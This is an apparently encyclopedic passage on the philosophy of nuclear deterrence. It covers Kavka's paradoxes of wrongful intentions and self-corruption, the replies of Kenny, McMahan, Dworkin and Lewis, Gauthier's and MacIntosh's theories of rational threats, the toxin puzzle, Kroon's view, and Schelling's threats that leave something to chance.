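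In a Special Deterrent Situation, retaliating would be wrong by definition. But forming the intention to retaliate is probably the defender's only way to prevent a terrible injustice, and it will very likely work, so there is only a small risk that the defender will end up killing innocent people. The case meets all the restrictions on Kavka's premise, so the defender should do what has the best expected consequences, which is to form the intention. It is therefore right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, which contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

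Kavka explained the conflict by what he called the autonomous effects of intentions, which are the effects an intention has whether or not anyone acts on it. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, so it makes sense to judge them by those acts. A deterrent intention also influences the attacker, and in N's case that influence matters most. If the intention works, the occasion for carrying it out never arises. A defender, unlike the man who wants to kill his neighbour, can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

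In *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, Seager (1984) defined a moral paradox as a situation in which principles that seem about equally acceptable lead to radically different verdicts on the same act. Here, forming the intention to retaliate is right by Kavka's premise and wrong by the Wrongful Intentions Principle. In *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, Lee (1985) showed that other paradoxes of deterrence have the same form. For example, replacing "right" with "rational" produces a puzzle about rationality, on which Kavka and Gauthier disagreed.

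### Is the intention wrong anyway?

In his book, Kavka restated the problem as three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that it would be wrong to retaliate. The second is that it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, since nothing else will reliably prevent the attack. The third is that if doing something would be wrong, so is forming the intention to do it.

According to Kavka, the American Catholic bishops seemed to accept all three without acknowledging the conflict. They condemned the use of nuclear weapons but conditionally accepted deterrence. In Britain, Cardinal Basil Hume took a similar position and admitted that it was strange.

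Kenny rejected the claim that the intention is permissible. In *The Logic of Deterrence* he wrote that the Wrongful Intentions Principle is difficult to deny and is not peculiar to Catholic theology. He also considered an argument by Gerard Hughes. Suppose it is my duty to prevent the occasion for acting on an intention, and I can be sure that having the intention will prevent it. Is the intention still clearly immoral? Kenny answered that nobody can intend to do something in circumstances they believe will never occur. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, found this answer much too quick, because people can form intentions for contingencies they don't expect.

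Kavka thought that the defender needs only a good enough chance of success, not certainty, and that Kenny's only reason for demanding more was the principle in dispute. This is a fair reply, but it will not persuade someone who shares Kenny's view of morality. As Lackey put it, Kenny's ideal is that each person should choose not to be a murderer, which is different from wanting as few murders as possible. Lackey could not refute that ideal, but he complained that Kenny never defended it. He also reported that most American philosophers who wrote about deterrence had sided with Kavka.

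Others tried to defend the principle with examples. Lackey imagined someone who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he will probably never meet one. The resolution is still plainly wrong. Kavka agreed, but pointed out that it does not prevent anything.

He changed the story so that your family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches you. The minority has spies who might detect a bluff, so only a sincere readiness to spit will keep its members away. He thought it would then be permissible to form the intention to spit. But spitting is trivial next to a massacre, whereas nuclear retaliation may be as bad as the attack it is meant to deter.

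James Sterba's example is closer in this respect. A gunman sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. He expects the threat to work, but he is still wrong to make it. Kavka replied only that the verdict becomes less clear if you stole the money from the gunman and he needs it for an operation to save his child's life. The example probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

### McMahan's argument from risk

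McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposed nuclear deterrence but thought that Kenny had given a bad reason for doing so. He agreed that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires a state to threaten, and that real deterrence involves an intention to use them. Even if a president were bluffing, the officers below him would have to be willing to fire, because an enemy would soon discover a bluff at every level. But McMahan disputed the principle that the intention is wrong in itself.

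McMahan asked whether the ban on such intentions is absolute. If it is not, a supporter of deterrence can argue that peace and freedom outweigh it. If it is absolute, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as using nuclear weapons, which he found absurd. He doubted that even the bishops believed the two were equally wrong, since they would never conditionally accept burning cities.

McMahan then described two small countries threatened by the same nuclear power. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have scruples about retaliating and deliberately avoid deciding, though they know they might well retaliate under pressure. The enemy senses their doubts, so it is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria.

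Suppose Sinceria, which would certainly retaliate if attacked, has a 1 percent chance of being attacked, and Incertia, which would retaliate half the time, has a 10 percent chance. Sinceria then has a 1 percent chance of using its weapons, and Incertia has a 5 percent chance. Yet the argument from wrongful intention implies that only Sinceria's policy is wrong.

In another of his examples, a head of state has sole control of the weapons and knows she would never use them. Her bluff will almost certainly protect millions of people, and nobody can fire without her. But she has to deceive her officers, who therefore intend to fire if she tells them to. If such intentions are absolutely forbidden, her policy is wrong. McMahan thought she would have a duty to follow it.

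McMahan proposed a different argument, that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing wrong or to support a policy under which others may do wrong in one's name. Citizens who support nuclear deterrence risk their government murdering millions of people with their authorization. This objection is not absolute, and McMahan accepted that its force depends partly on the size of the risk. That brings him closer to Kavka than their conclusions suggest. Kavka's defender takes a small risk by definition, so both men need to know how large the real risk is.

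### Harm as a means

Gerald Dworkin thought McMahan had given up on intentions too soon. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) described forming an intention as committing oneself to actions, beliefs and values. He argued that its moral significance lies in how other people's interests enter into one's reasoning. To separate this from the size of the risk, he compared six arrangements, some technically impossible. He assumed throughout that using nuclear weapons would be wrong.

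| Arrangement | How it works | Dworkin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The defender intends to retaliate and makes this known | Wrong |
| Bluff | The defender secretly decides never to fire | Permissible |
| Retaliation machine | A device launches the defender's missiles automatically after an attack | Wrong |
| Mere possession | The defender keeps the arsenal and makes clear that it has no plans to use it | Doubtful, because it might still retaliate |
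| Autoretaliator | A device diverts half of the incoming missiles to enemy cities chosen in advance | Wrong |
| Bounce-back | A device returns half of the incoming missiles to wherever they came from | Permissible |

The important comparison is between the autoretaliator and the bounce-back device, which put the same civilians at the same risk if the enemy keeps its missiles near cities. If the enemy moves its people out of danger, a defender with an autoretaliator has to choose new targets, because the plan works only if civilians remain at risk. A defender with a bounce-back device doesn't have to change anything if the enemy moves its missiles away from the cities. Dworkin concluded that the danger to civilians is a means with the autoretaliator but only a foreseen side effect with the bounce-back device.

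He also answered McMahan by arguing that two acts can both be forbidden without being equally wrong, so an opponent of deterrence does not have to say that it is as bad as nuclear war. Dworkin said that the officers under the bluffing head of state intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate. This distinction is thin, because the order that missile crews train to obey is the order to launch.

Kavka granted that someone who would use only the bounce-back device may be a better person than someone who would use the autoretaliator, but he denied that this makes using the autoretaliator wrong. He argued that if a stick of dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window, even though it might hurt a passer-by. But you would be just as safe if the street were empty, so the example is closer to the bounce-back device than to the autoretaliator.

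The two also disagreed about what a defender owes to the people it endangers. Dworkin thought the defender should be able to give those people a justification for its threat. The United States could hardly tell Soviet civilians that its threats protected them from American missiles, because giving up the missiles would protect them better. Kavka thought this standard was too strict. A state can justify quarantine without showing that it benefits each infected person, and it can allow private cars without showing that non-drivers gain.

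Dworkin had anticipated the comparison with cars. People accept some accidental deaths, but he did not believe they would accept an institution that deliberately killed as many people. Kavka replied that society accepts private child-rearing, although families deliberately hurt thousands of children every year. That misses Dworkin's point, because families do not provide their benefits *by* hurting children. Kavka's original defence is better. He argued that the intention may save so many lives that even using people as a means is not a decisive objection.

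### A good person cannot form the intention

Suppose Kavka is right that the defender ought to form the intention to retaliate. Kavka argued that she cannot form it if she is both rational and morally good, because she knows she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If she does not treat those reasons as conclusive for her, she is not good. If she does but is still disposed to retaliate, she is not rational.

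She could promise herself that she will do it, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. A rational intention must be based on reasons for doing the thing, and her only reasons are for *having* the intention. He later made a similar point with a puzzle about someone offered a prize for intending to drink a toxin.

This happens because an intention is both the end of one act, forming it, and the start of another, carrying it out. Normally the reasons for forming an intention are also reasons for carrying it out, so nobody has to ask which act to judge it by. In a Special Deterrent Situation, the agent has reason to form the intention to retaliate and reason not to carry it out.

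The result contradicts what Kavka calls the Right-Good Principle, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Here a vengeful person can do the right thing, while a good person's virtue prevents her from doing it, even though she lacks neither knowledge nor courage.

One might doubt that an act can be right for someone who cannot perform it. In the 1987 version, Kavka says that it would be right for agents to form the intention "if they could", which weakens the claim a little. The conflict with the Right-Good Principle remains, because less scrupulous people can form the intention that the good person cannot.

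### Corrupting oneself

A defender who cannot bring herself to retaliate could leave the job to what Kavka calls a retaliation-agent. Strategists had considered using people with a strong desire to punish the offence, or machines that retaliate automatically. Kavka added a third kind of agent, the defender's own future self.

If no vengeful subordinate or machine is available, she may have to make herself willing to retaliate. A promise to herself will not do this, so she has to start a process, such as re-education, that will change her values until she cares more about retribution than about the lives of innocent people. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

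Kavka's premise about catastrophes implies that it can be right for a good person to make herself less virtuous on purpose. Yet most people believe that doing so is wrong, a belief Kavka calls the Virtue Preservation Principle. The same conflict can arise without nuclear weapons. Donald Regan suggested to Kavka the example of a villain who credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself.

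The defender who corrupts herself risks becoming someone who chooses to kill, like a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang. Her risk differs from that of someone who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, deliberately taking the chance that he may kill a pedestrian by accident. Kavka's premise allows a small risk of either kind, but an absolutist might reasonably object more strongly to becoming a murderer than to causing an accident.

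A machine would spare her this change of character. Kavka argued that the person who sets one up does not intend to retaliate, but at most intends to risk starting a process that may end in retaliation. Whether that is wrong depends mainly on the possible harms and benefits and how likely they are. Lackey described a case in which he thought many people would allow the machine. In this case, the machine is the only way to cut the chance of a nuclear attack from 90 percent to 10 percent, the state would never strike first, and using the machine would not kill substantially more people than an attack on a state without one.

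An obvious objection is that good people would struggle to corrupt themselves, so a defender would do better to bluff. Kavka replied that she can bluff while she tries to change. If the disaster is terrible enough, even a small chance of success is worth having. He added that some agents, perhaps including the nuclear powers, are already corrupt enough to retaliate. If their willingness to do so prevents an attack, it could be wrong for them to reform. This version of the paradox is harder to dismiss because it only requires people to stay as they are.

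Thomas Nagel had written that the idea of a justified sacrifice of one's moral integrity is incoherent, because making a justified sacrifice would preserve one's integrity. Kavka agreed that this would be so if people could lose their virtue only by acting wrongly. But a person can also do something right that she expects to make her a worse person later. For example, she may make an admirable decision to enter the re-education programme and no longer be admirable when she comes out.

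Some opponents of deterrence argued that intending to use nuclear weapons corrupts those who intend it. McMahan found it bizarre to object to the policy because it might be bad for President Reagan or Mrs Thatcher, rather than because millions would die if it failed. The danger to those millions is a good reason not to make virtue the main issue, though it does not show that virtue has no weight.

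Kavka was unsure what to think. He imagined three people in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and we suspect that he cares too much about his own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting himself, and we wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails, and we are inclined to admire him most.

Kavka traced all these paradoxes to a conflict between how people judge acts and how they judge persons. People who care only about consequences can accept his conclusions, and people who care only about character and the will can reject them, but he thought most of us care about both. He admitted that he had no entirely satisfactory solution.

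### Lewis on the person who would do wrong

Lewis agreed with Kavka that such an intention can be right. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* he saw no contradiction, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts that can be judged separately. But the same person performs both. If American deterrence depended on officers who were ready to carry out useless massacres, those officers would be great patriots who had protected their country in the best way possible, and they would also be "fiends in human shape".

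Lewis could not excuse vengeance on the wrong people, and most of the victims would be subjects of the Soviet regime who obeyed it out of fear. He did not despise those who would retaliate merely for being vengeful. He thought that people who love their country can hardly avoid some hostility towards its enemies, and he refused to reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his countrymen.

Lewis concluded that such an officer "does right and would do wrong". He saw no need for a single overall judgment, which only a God who had to send the whole man to heaven or hell would require. The case would be simpler if the officer had started out good and then corrupted himself, because he would have been good at first and evil later. Lewis thought it more likely that someone would just stop trying to improve, so that good and evil would be mixed in him all along.

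The Devil's bargain, in which someone gives up his soul to save seven others, raises the same problem in a purer form. In hell the hero loses his pure heart and becomes a hater of God, like the other damned souls. A Christian might say that he is no hero, because nobody should trade with the Devil, much as Kenny says that the defender should not form the intention. Or a Christian might say that he is not truly damned, because of how he came to be in that state. Lewis also considered the answer closest to Kavka's, that he is first a hero and then damned.

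Lewis rejected the case as bogus, but the philosopher Robert Adams pointed out to him that the Devil could still offer a fraudulent bargain. Someone who accepted it would be gullible and lacking in faith rather than heroic. Lewis took a similar view of officers who adopted wicked intentions because they believed deterrence needed them. He thought they would have been wrong to do so, because less would have deterred the enemy, and that the country ought to remove them from their posts at once.

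### Does real deterrence need a wrongful intention?

Lewis thought it did not, partly because no commander could know that retaliation was useless. In his 1987 book, Kavka was less sure. He looked at two policies that might deter without an immoral intention. Under "Scrupulous Retaliation", a state intends to strike only military and economic targets far from cities. Under "No Intention", the state's leaders wait until an attack comes to decide whether to retaliate.

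Kavka agreed that either policy would probably deter cautious governments like those of the 1980s. He worried that reckless leaders might come to power later, and that other states would be slow to see that they were reckless, as they had been with Hitler. An enemy could also weaken a scrupulous policy by moving its most valuable assets into cities. If the policy made war more likely, it might increase the danger to the civilians it was supposed to spare.

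Another difficulty for the No Intention policy is that a state might intend to retaliate even if its president has not made up his mind. Kavka suggested that a group intends to do something if it has the means and plans to do it and would be likely to do it when the occasion arose. A state can meet that test because its plans, crews and chain of command make retaliation likely. It could meet it even if every member secretly opposed retaliating, as long as each would go along in the mistaken belief that the others were in favour.

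Kavka concluded that nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence requires an immoral intention. But by then he thought that the Wrongful Intentions Principle should not apply to Special Deterrent Situations. He conceded that something is still wrong with the intention and with the person who has it, but he did not think it follows that forming the intention is wrong. A defender of nuclear deterrence who accepts this still has to show that its benefits outweigh its harms and answer moral objections unrelated to intentions.

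## Whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that failed

Kavka's paradoxes are about what a defender morally ought to do. A similar problem faces a defender that ignores morality and cares only about its own ends. An act is instrumentally rational if it serves the agent's ends, and in this sense three claims about nuclear threats all look plausible:

- It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention will probably prevent an attack.
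- It is irrational to retaliate once an attack has come, because retaliating makes the defender worse off.
- It is rational to form an intention only if it would be rational to carry it out.

At least one of these claims must be false, and philosophers disagree about which.

### When the intention pays

Suppose an attack has probability *q* if the defender has no intention of retaliating, and probability *p* if it does. Assume that a defender with the intention would certainly retaliate and that a defender without it never would. In the earlier game, the defender gets 1 from peace, 0 from an attack it does not answer and −Y from an attack it does answer. Its expected payoff is 1 − *q* without the intention. With the intention, it is (1 − *p*) − *p*Y, which equals 1 − *p*(1 + Y). The intention therefore pays when

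*q* > *p*(1 + Y).

If Y is 0.5 and *q* is 0.30, *p* must be below 0.20 for the intention to raise the expected payoff. An intention that lowers the risk of attack to 0.10 raises the expected payoff from 0.70 to 0.85. One that lowers the risk only to 0.25 reduces the expected payoff to 0.625, even though an attack is less likely.

| Loss from retaliating (Y) | If *q* is 0.30, *p* must be below |
|---|---|
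| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.01 |

The inequality expresses, in the game's notation, a rule that David Gauthier defended in 1984. As Gauthier (1994) recalled in *Assure and Threaten*, the agent weights the benefit of a successful threat and the loss from a failed one by their probabilities, then compares the total with what she would expect without a threat. Kavka's condition for saving lives has the same form, with Y equal to deaths from retaliation divided by deaths from the attack.

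### Gauthier's argument for retaliating

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that it can be rational to retaliate after a threat has failed. He reasoned that a rational agent cannot intend to do something she knows to be irrational. If intending to retaliate benefits her, it is rational to have that intention. Retaliating must therefore also be rational, even though doing nothing would be better for her once the threat has failed.

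In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh notes that it sounds like a non sequitur to argue that retaliation is rational because it would be useful if it were. Nobody should reason like that about an ordinary matter of fact. But MacIntosh allows that rationality could be different, because what counts as rational may itself depend on what is useful.

Gauthier argues by comparing two kinds of agent. A "straightforward maximizer" always picks the act with the best expected results from that moment on. The other kind picks the disposition with the best expected results and then acts on it. The straightforward maximizer cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate, because she knows she would back out. The other agent can, so she will usually do better. Gauthier thought we should judge a way of deliberating by what it makes possible, including a sincere threat, and not only by the acts it leads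 to.

Suppose the defender's intention to retaliate lowers the risk of attack from 0.30 to 0.10, but an attack comes anyway. The defender now gets a payoff of 0 by doing nothing or −0.5 by retaliating. On Gauthier's 1984 theory, it retaliates if the threat was a good bet when it was made. It may back out if circumstances have changed in ways it did not foresee, or if it discovers that it had no good reason to make the threat, for example because this attacker could never have been deterred. The threat's failure alone is not a reason to back out, because the defender allowed for that risk from the start.

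The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment ensured that the defender would carry out the threat. The calculation does assume that retaliation is certain, but Gauthier wanted to show that the defender's rationality was enough to guarantee it without a precommitment.

Gauthier's argument that rational people must act morally also depended on this question, though he conceded that acting morally may be worse for them. Parfit (2001) tried again to refute him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

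### Lewis's two verdicts

Lewis judged the intention and the act separately here too, so he rejected the principle that the two must be rational or irrational together. Gauthier had called this position inconsistent, arguing that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must accept the acts it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis replied that it is consistent to approve of the intention and condemn the act, because they are different things. He admitted that forming the intention to retaliate, as the defender should, may unfortunately cause it to retaliate later, when it shouldn't.

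Lewis also considered an argument on Gauthier's side. Muttering "I shall retaliate" is not enough to form an intention. You would have to give yourself something that would move you to act, such as a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy one of your desires, so it would seem instrumentally rational.

Lewis answered that carrying out the threat would be rational only in a minimal sense. A defender who wants as little destruction as possible might implant in herself a desire for revenge. If she then retaliates, she satisfies that desire but does not serve her desires as a whole.

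Lewis's position is consistent, but it leaves the practical question of how a rational person could get herself to intend something she already judges irrational.

### Vorobej's objection

In *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), Mark Vorobej criticized Gauthier's theory while accepting some of its premises. According to MacIntosh, he granted that an act is rational if it expresses the best disposition to have, and that an intention and the act it calls for are rational or irrational together. But the best disposition before an attack is not the best one afterwards. In the example above, being disposed to retaliate is worth more than not being so disposed before the attack (0.85 compared with 0.70), but less after it (−0.5 compared with 0).

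So even on Gauthier's theory, the defender should drop the disposition once the attack has happened. Retaliating is then irrational, and if the defender can foresee this, so is intending to retaliate. Vorobej inferred that the intention is irrational because the act is, reversing Gauthier's inference from a rational intention to a rational act.

Gauthier could reply that recalculating after the attack counts the same risk twice, since the defender already allowed for failure when it made the threat. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing because the threat can no longer prevent the attack, as it might have when the defender made it, and only the harm of retaliating is left. Gauthier could also say that it is best to be the sort of agent who stands by old dispositions. But after the attack, it is best to be the sort who reconsiders them.

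MacIntosh considers other ways an intention might make the later act rational. An intention might be like a promise to oneself, which would give an agent who cared about keeping promises a reason to retaliate, but the defender in this example cares only about limiting harm. Forming an intention might also mean that the agent stops thinking about the question. But after an attack she has every reason to think again, and if she had made herself unable to, she would be acting in a daze, not choosing rationally.

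This is a more serious objection than Lewis's, because Gauthier cannot answer it by repeating that the intention was useful. It *was* useful, but the defender needs a reason for letting the earlier calculation settle what it does now. (Some decision theories avoid the problem by having the agent choose a whole policy instead of one act at a time.)

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows that the same difficulty arises in a case with no threat and nothing as horrific as nuclear war. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention at midnight, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and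 you are free to change your mind after you receive the money.

This looks like easy money, until you try to earn it:

1. You plan to collect the money and leave the toxin alone. But then you do not intend to drink it, and the scanner will find this out.
2. You decide that you will have to drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference.
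3. You decide to intend tonight to drink it and to change your mind tomorrow. But someone who plans to change her mind does not have the intention. At most, she intends to intend.
4. You look for a way to bind yourself, such as signing away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. The contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the terms.
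5. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and repeat "I will drink that toxin".

Kavka explained this the same way he explained deterrence. An intention has to rest on reasons for *acting*, and the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. He compared intentions to beliefs, which people cannot adopt just because they would be rewarded for having them. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, a later paper on the puzzle, philosophers widely agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to, though some dissent.

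A rational defender has the same difficulty, which is why Kavka thought she might need an indirect method such as self-corruption.

Gauthier thought that a rational person would form the intention and then drink the toxin. She would end up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. He imagined her spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of her intention, it would be worth the discomfort. So it must be better still, Gauthier argued, to make up her mind to drink the toxin and avoid the miserable night.

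But the couch example shows only that you benefit from making sure you will drink. If you are strapped to the couch, you have no choice to make in the morning. Without the straps, you have to decide whether to drink after the money is already yours, and Gauthier's critics think drinking would then be a mistake.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, was one of those critics. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he proposed, roughly, that an agent should stick to a plan against her present preferences only if she would not regret doing so once the plan was finished. Someone who resolves to have one drink at dinner may want a second, but she will be glad the next day if she refused it. Someone who drinks the toxin, however, will wish she hadn't. A defender who retaliated and survived would presumably have the same regret.

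### Why Gauthier gave up the failed threat

In 1994 Gauthier still thought it rational to drink the toxin, but no longer thought it rational to carry out an apocalyptic threat that had failed. He admitted this was embarrassing, since he had defended deterrence more than once. He explained the change by distinguishing threats from what he called assurances.

In his example of an assurance, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and another's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The second farmer will help only if she expects help in return. The first is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping her once his own crops are in. But if he sincerely promises to help and keeps his word, he is still better off than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone.

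In the example of a threat, two farms share a lane. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop maintaining the shared stretch, because she knows that the other farmer will have to maintain it anyway. He threatens to let it fall apart. If she ignores him and he carries out the threat, he has no usable lane. If he had said nothing, he would have had to maintain it alone, which he prefers to having no usable lane.

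*Assure and Threaten* proposes a test for whether an agent should keep a commitment. She compares how well her life will go if she keeps it with how well it would have gone if she had made no commitment. If keeping it leaves her at least as well off, she should keep it. If not, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

| Commitment | If she keeps it | If she had made none | Keep it? |
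|---|---|---|---|
| Return a neighbour's help | A shared harvest | A harvest alone | Yes |
| Pay $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 | She has an object worth the price to her | She does not have it | Yes |
| Meet someone "come what may", forgetting an important interview | She is badly prepared | She has time to prepare | No |
| Drink the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
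| Let the lane fall apart | No usable lane | A lane she maintains alone | No |

The $100 offer shows why the test compares making the commitment with making none, rather than with making the best one available. If a buyer would pay only when she still thought she had made the lowest possible offer, nobody would sell to her.

A defender that retaliates fails the test. It ends up with −Y, while without the threat it could have expected 1 − *q*, which is never below zero. Gauthier now rejected the claim that forming the intention could be rational, since a rational agent can't sincerely threaten to do what she knows she would have no reason to do. In 1984 he had thought it enough for the threat to have been a good bet, but he now thought that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was not to her advantage, however reasonable it seemed at the time. The farmer who has to return a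 favour has learned that his promise was to his advantage, since his neighbour would not have helped without it.

The test also excludes some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer values harvesting alone at 5. Exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20 percent chance of being worth 0, for an average of 6.4. He would like to promise to return her help, but if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it. He can therefore rationally promise only to help if things turn out well. On her own scale, the neighbour expects 8 if she relies on that conditional promise, 9 if she doesn't help, and 10 if he promises without conditions. She therefore doesn't help, and because he is rational, both expect less than they would from an unconditional promise.

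Gauthier softened this result by applying the test to whole policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In such cases it can be rational to carry out a failed threat. He excluded apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the agent if they failed, because no policy could already have brought enough benefit to make up for that.

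A nuclear threat that has kept the peace for decades is harder to classify than Gauthier suggests. Suppose each year of peace is worth 1, and that without the threat an attack would have come in the first year. After forty years an attack comes anyway, and the defender retaliates, which makes things worse by a Y of 0.5. The defender is still 39.5 better off than it would have been without the policy, so retaliating passes the test. If the attack had come in the first year, retaliating would have failed it. Whether a nuclear threat is apocalyptic in his sense therefore depends on how much worse retaliation makes things and on how long deterrence has already worked, so a new nuclear state would find it hardest to make the threat sincerely.

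### MacIntosh's criticism of both theories

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argued that Vorobej's objection also undermines Gauthier's second theory. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do best to form a new intention and leave for Florida, because his desires, which haven't changed, now support breaking the promise. The neighbour can foresee this and will not help. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Gauthier suggested to him that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agreed, but doubted that any agent could avoid the problem while her desires stayed the same.

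MacIntosh also questioned the reason for giving up threats. The second theory protects the defender from the unlikely prospect of having to make a disaster worse, but leaves it much more exposed to attack. In the example above, refusing to threaten lowers its expected payoff from 0.85 to 0.70. MacIntosh thought that Gauthier, in choosing intentions, had in effect switched from comparing expected results to avoiding the worst possible one. Both approaches have some appeal, and Gauthier's basic standard, that the right way of deliberating is the one that makes life go best, does not obviously favour the cautious one.

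MacIntosh mainly objected that the second theory gives contradictory advice. Suppose the defender could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. This would probably save her from an attack, so she ought to do it. But it would also give her an intention that the theory forbids, so she ought not to. Gauthier could reply that the theory restricts only the intentions a rational agent can form by deciding, so she may still acquire others in other ways. The advice is then consistent, but a rational agent may have to arrange to become someone who acts against the interests she has now, a result Gauthier had wanted his theory to avoid.

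In his own solution, MacIntosh rejected the assumption, shared by Gauthier and his critics, that the agent's desires stay fixed. He argued that she is rationally required to change her desires if doing so would serve the ones she has now. A defender who wants to minimize harm should therefore come to want to minimize all harm except the harm she had to threaten to deter an attack. She can then form the intention to retaliate, and will not back out after an attack, because retaliating would serve her new desires. On this view it is rational to retaliate, as Gauthier first held, but only because the defender has come to want to.

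This also answers Lewis, who had imagined someone adding a desire for revenge to a set of desires that conflict with it. MacIntosh's defender instead revises the set to remove the conflict.

The weak point is how the desires change. MacIntosh thought that a fully rational person would need no hypnotist or pill, because her desires would change as soon as she saw that changing them was useful, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. If so, the toxin puzzle should be easy, because you would just come to want to drink the toxin. MacIntosh could say that people who fail to do this are not fully rational. But evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while a prize for wanting to be ill does not make illness more attractive, so it is unclear why a rational person's desires should respond to the prize.

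### Kroon on the fragility of rationality

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, agreed with Lewis that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate and irrational to carry it out. Kroon rejected the claim, made by Kavka in 1978 and Gauthier in 1994, that a fully rational agent cannot form an intention that she knows it would be irrational to carry out.

One argument for that claim is that rational people are disposed to act rationally, so nobody disposed to retaliate can be fully rational. Kroon answered that a disposition does not have to hold in every conceivable situation. A glass is fragile even if some exotic process could keep it from shattering by altering its chemistry. Similarly, a person can be rational now even if Alzheimer's disease would make her irrational.

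The defender's role in arranging her own irrationality may seem to matter. Kroon imagined a woman named Smith who knows that a certain kind of attack would make her psychotic, with terrible results for her attackers. She refuses treatment because this prospect keeps them away, and her refusal seems sensible.

But Smith does not *intend* to become psychotic, whereas a defender has to intend to retaliate. Kroon thought the best argument against his view started from this difference. On that argument, an agent forms a conditional intention by imagining that the event has happened and deciding what to do, using the values she has now. A rational defender who does this will see that retaliation is useless and decide against it.

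Kroon replied that this leaves out emotion. The defender imagines her country destroyed after everything she did to prevent it. The thought makes her angry, and within the imagined situation she chooses revenge, though she knows revenge would be irrational. Her anger comes from how much she cares about what she would have lost, so she has not corrupted herself or acquired a new goal. Potential attackers know that people react like this, so she gets the weapons and makes sure that long reviews and delays will not stop her from using them.

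A defender who retaliates after an attack will have acted irrationally. Kroon accepted that luck plays a part in this. A defender whose threat works stays fully rational, but another with exactly the same motives may not if her threat fails.

Imagined anger can be a poor guide to what people do. Kroon himself compared it to the bravado people feel while watching a violent film. He thought it was more reliable when the victim would be one's own country than when it would be an ally, and he saw this as what had always been wrong with American promises to protect Western Europe. He also conceded that a defender who was rational when the attack came would not retaliate. The threat therefore depends on a real chance that she would stop being rational, and an attacker has to estimate that chance.

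It is also debatable whether her state of mind counts as an intention. Someone who knows she tends to lose her temper at family dinners may predict that she will shout at her brother but not intend to. Kroon's defender does more than predict, because she makes plans that rely on her anger, but she would still prefer not to retaliate if deterrence failed. Kroon was ready to give up the word "intention" if he had to. He thought her threat would still be serious enough to deter, because opponents who attacked would be betting that she would stay rational after they had destroyed her country.

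## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Kroon's defender deters an attack because she might lose her temper. Anger is only one way a nuclear war could begin without anyone coolly deciding to fight it. Schelling had already asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* how a country could use such possibilities as threats. Chapter 7 covers threats to punish with a probability below one, and chapter 8 covers dangers the threatening side does not fully control.

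### Scaling down a threat

Schelling used randomness to cut an oversized punishment down to a useful size, whereas poker players use it to keep opponents from guessing their plans. Unlike a promise, which has to be kept when it succeeds, a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. If a threat were certain to work, it could be as large as you like, since nobody would ever have to carry it out.

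But a threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The defender may have misjudged what the attacker wants, the warning may not get through, or the attacker may already be committed and unable to turn back. Schelling wrote P for the chance of such a failure. To limit the damage, the defender can make a fractional threat, which is a threat to carry out a punishment with a stated probability below one.

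Schelling's example has the same payoffs as the earlier game between attacker and defender, so an attacker that can be deterred at all will hold back if *r*, the probability of retaliation, is above 1/(1 + X).

The defender also has to think about the attacker that cannot be deterred. With probability 1 − P the threat works and the defender gets 1. With probability P the attack comes anyway, and the defender then loses Y with probability *r*. Its expected payoff is

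(1 − P) − P*r*Y.

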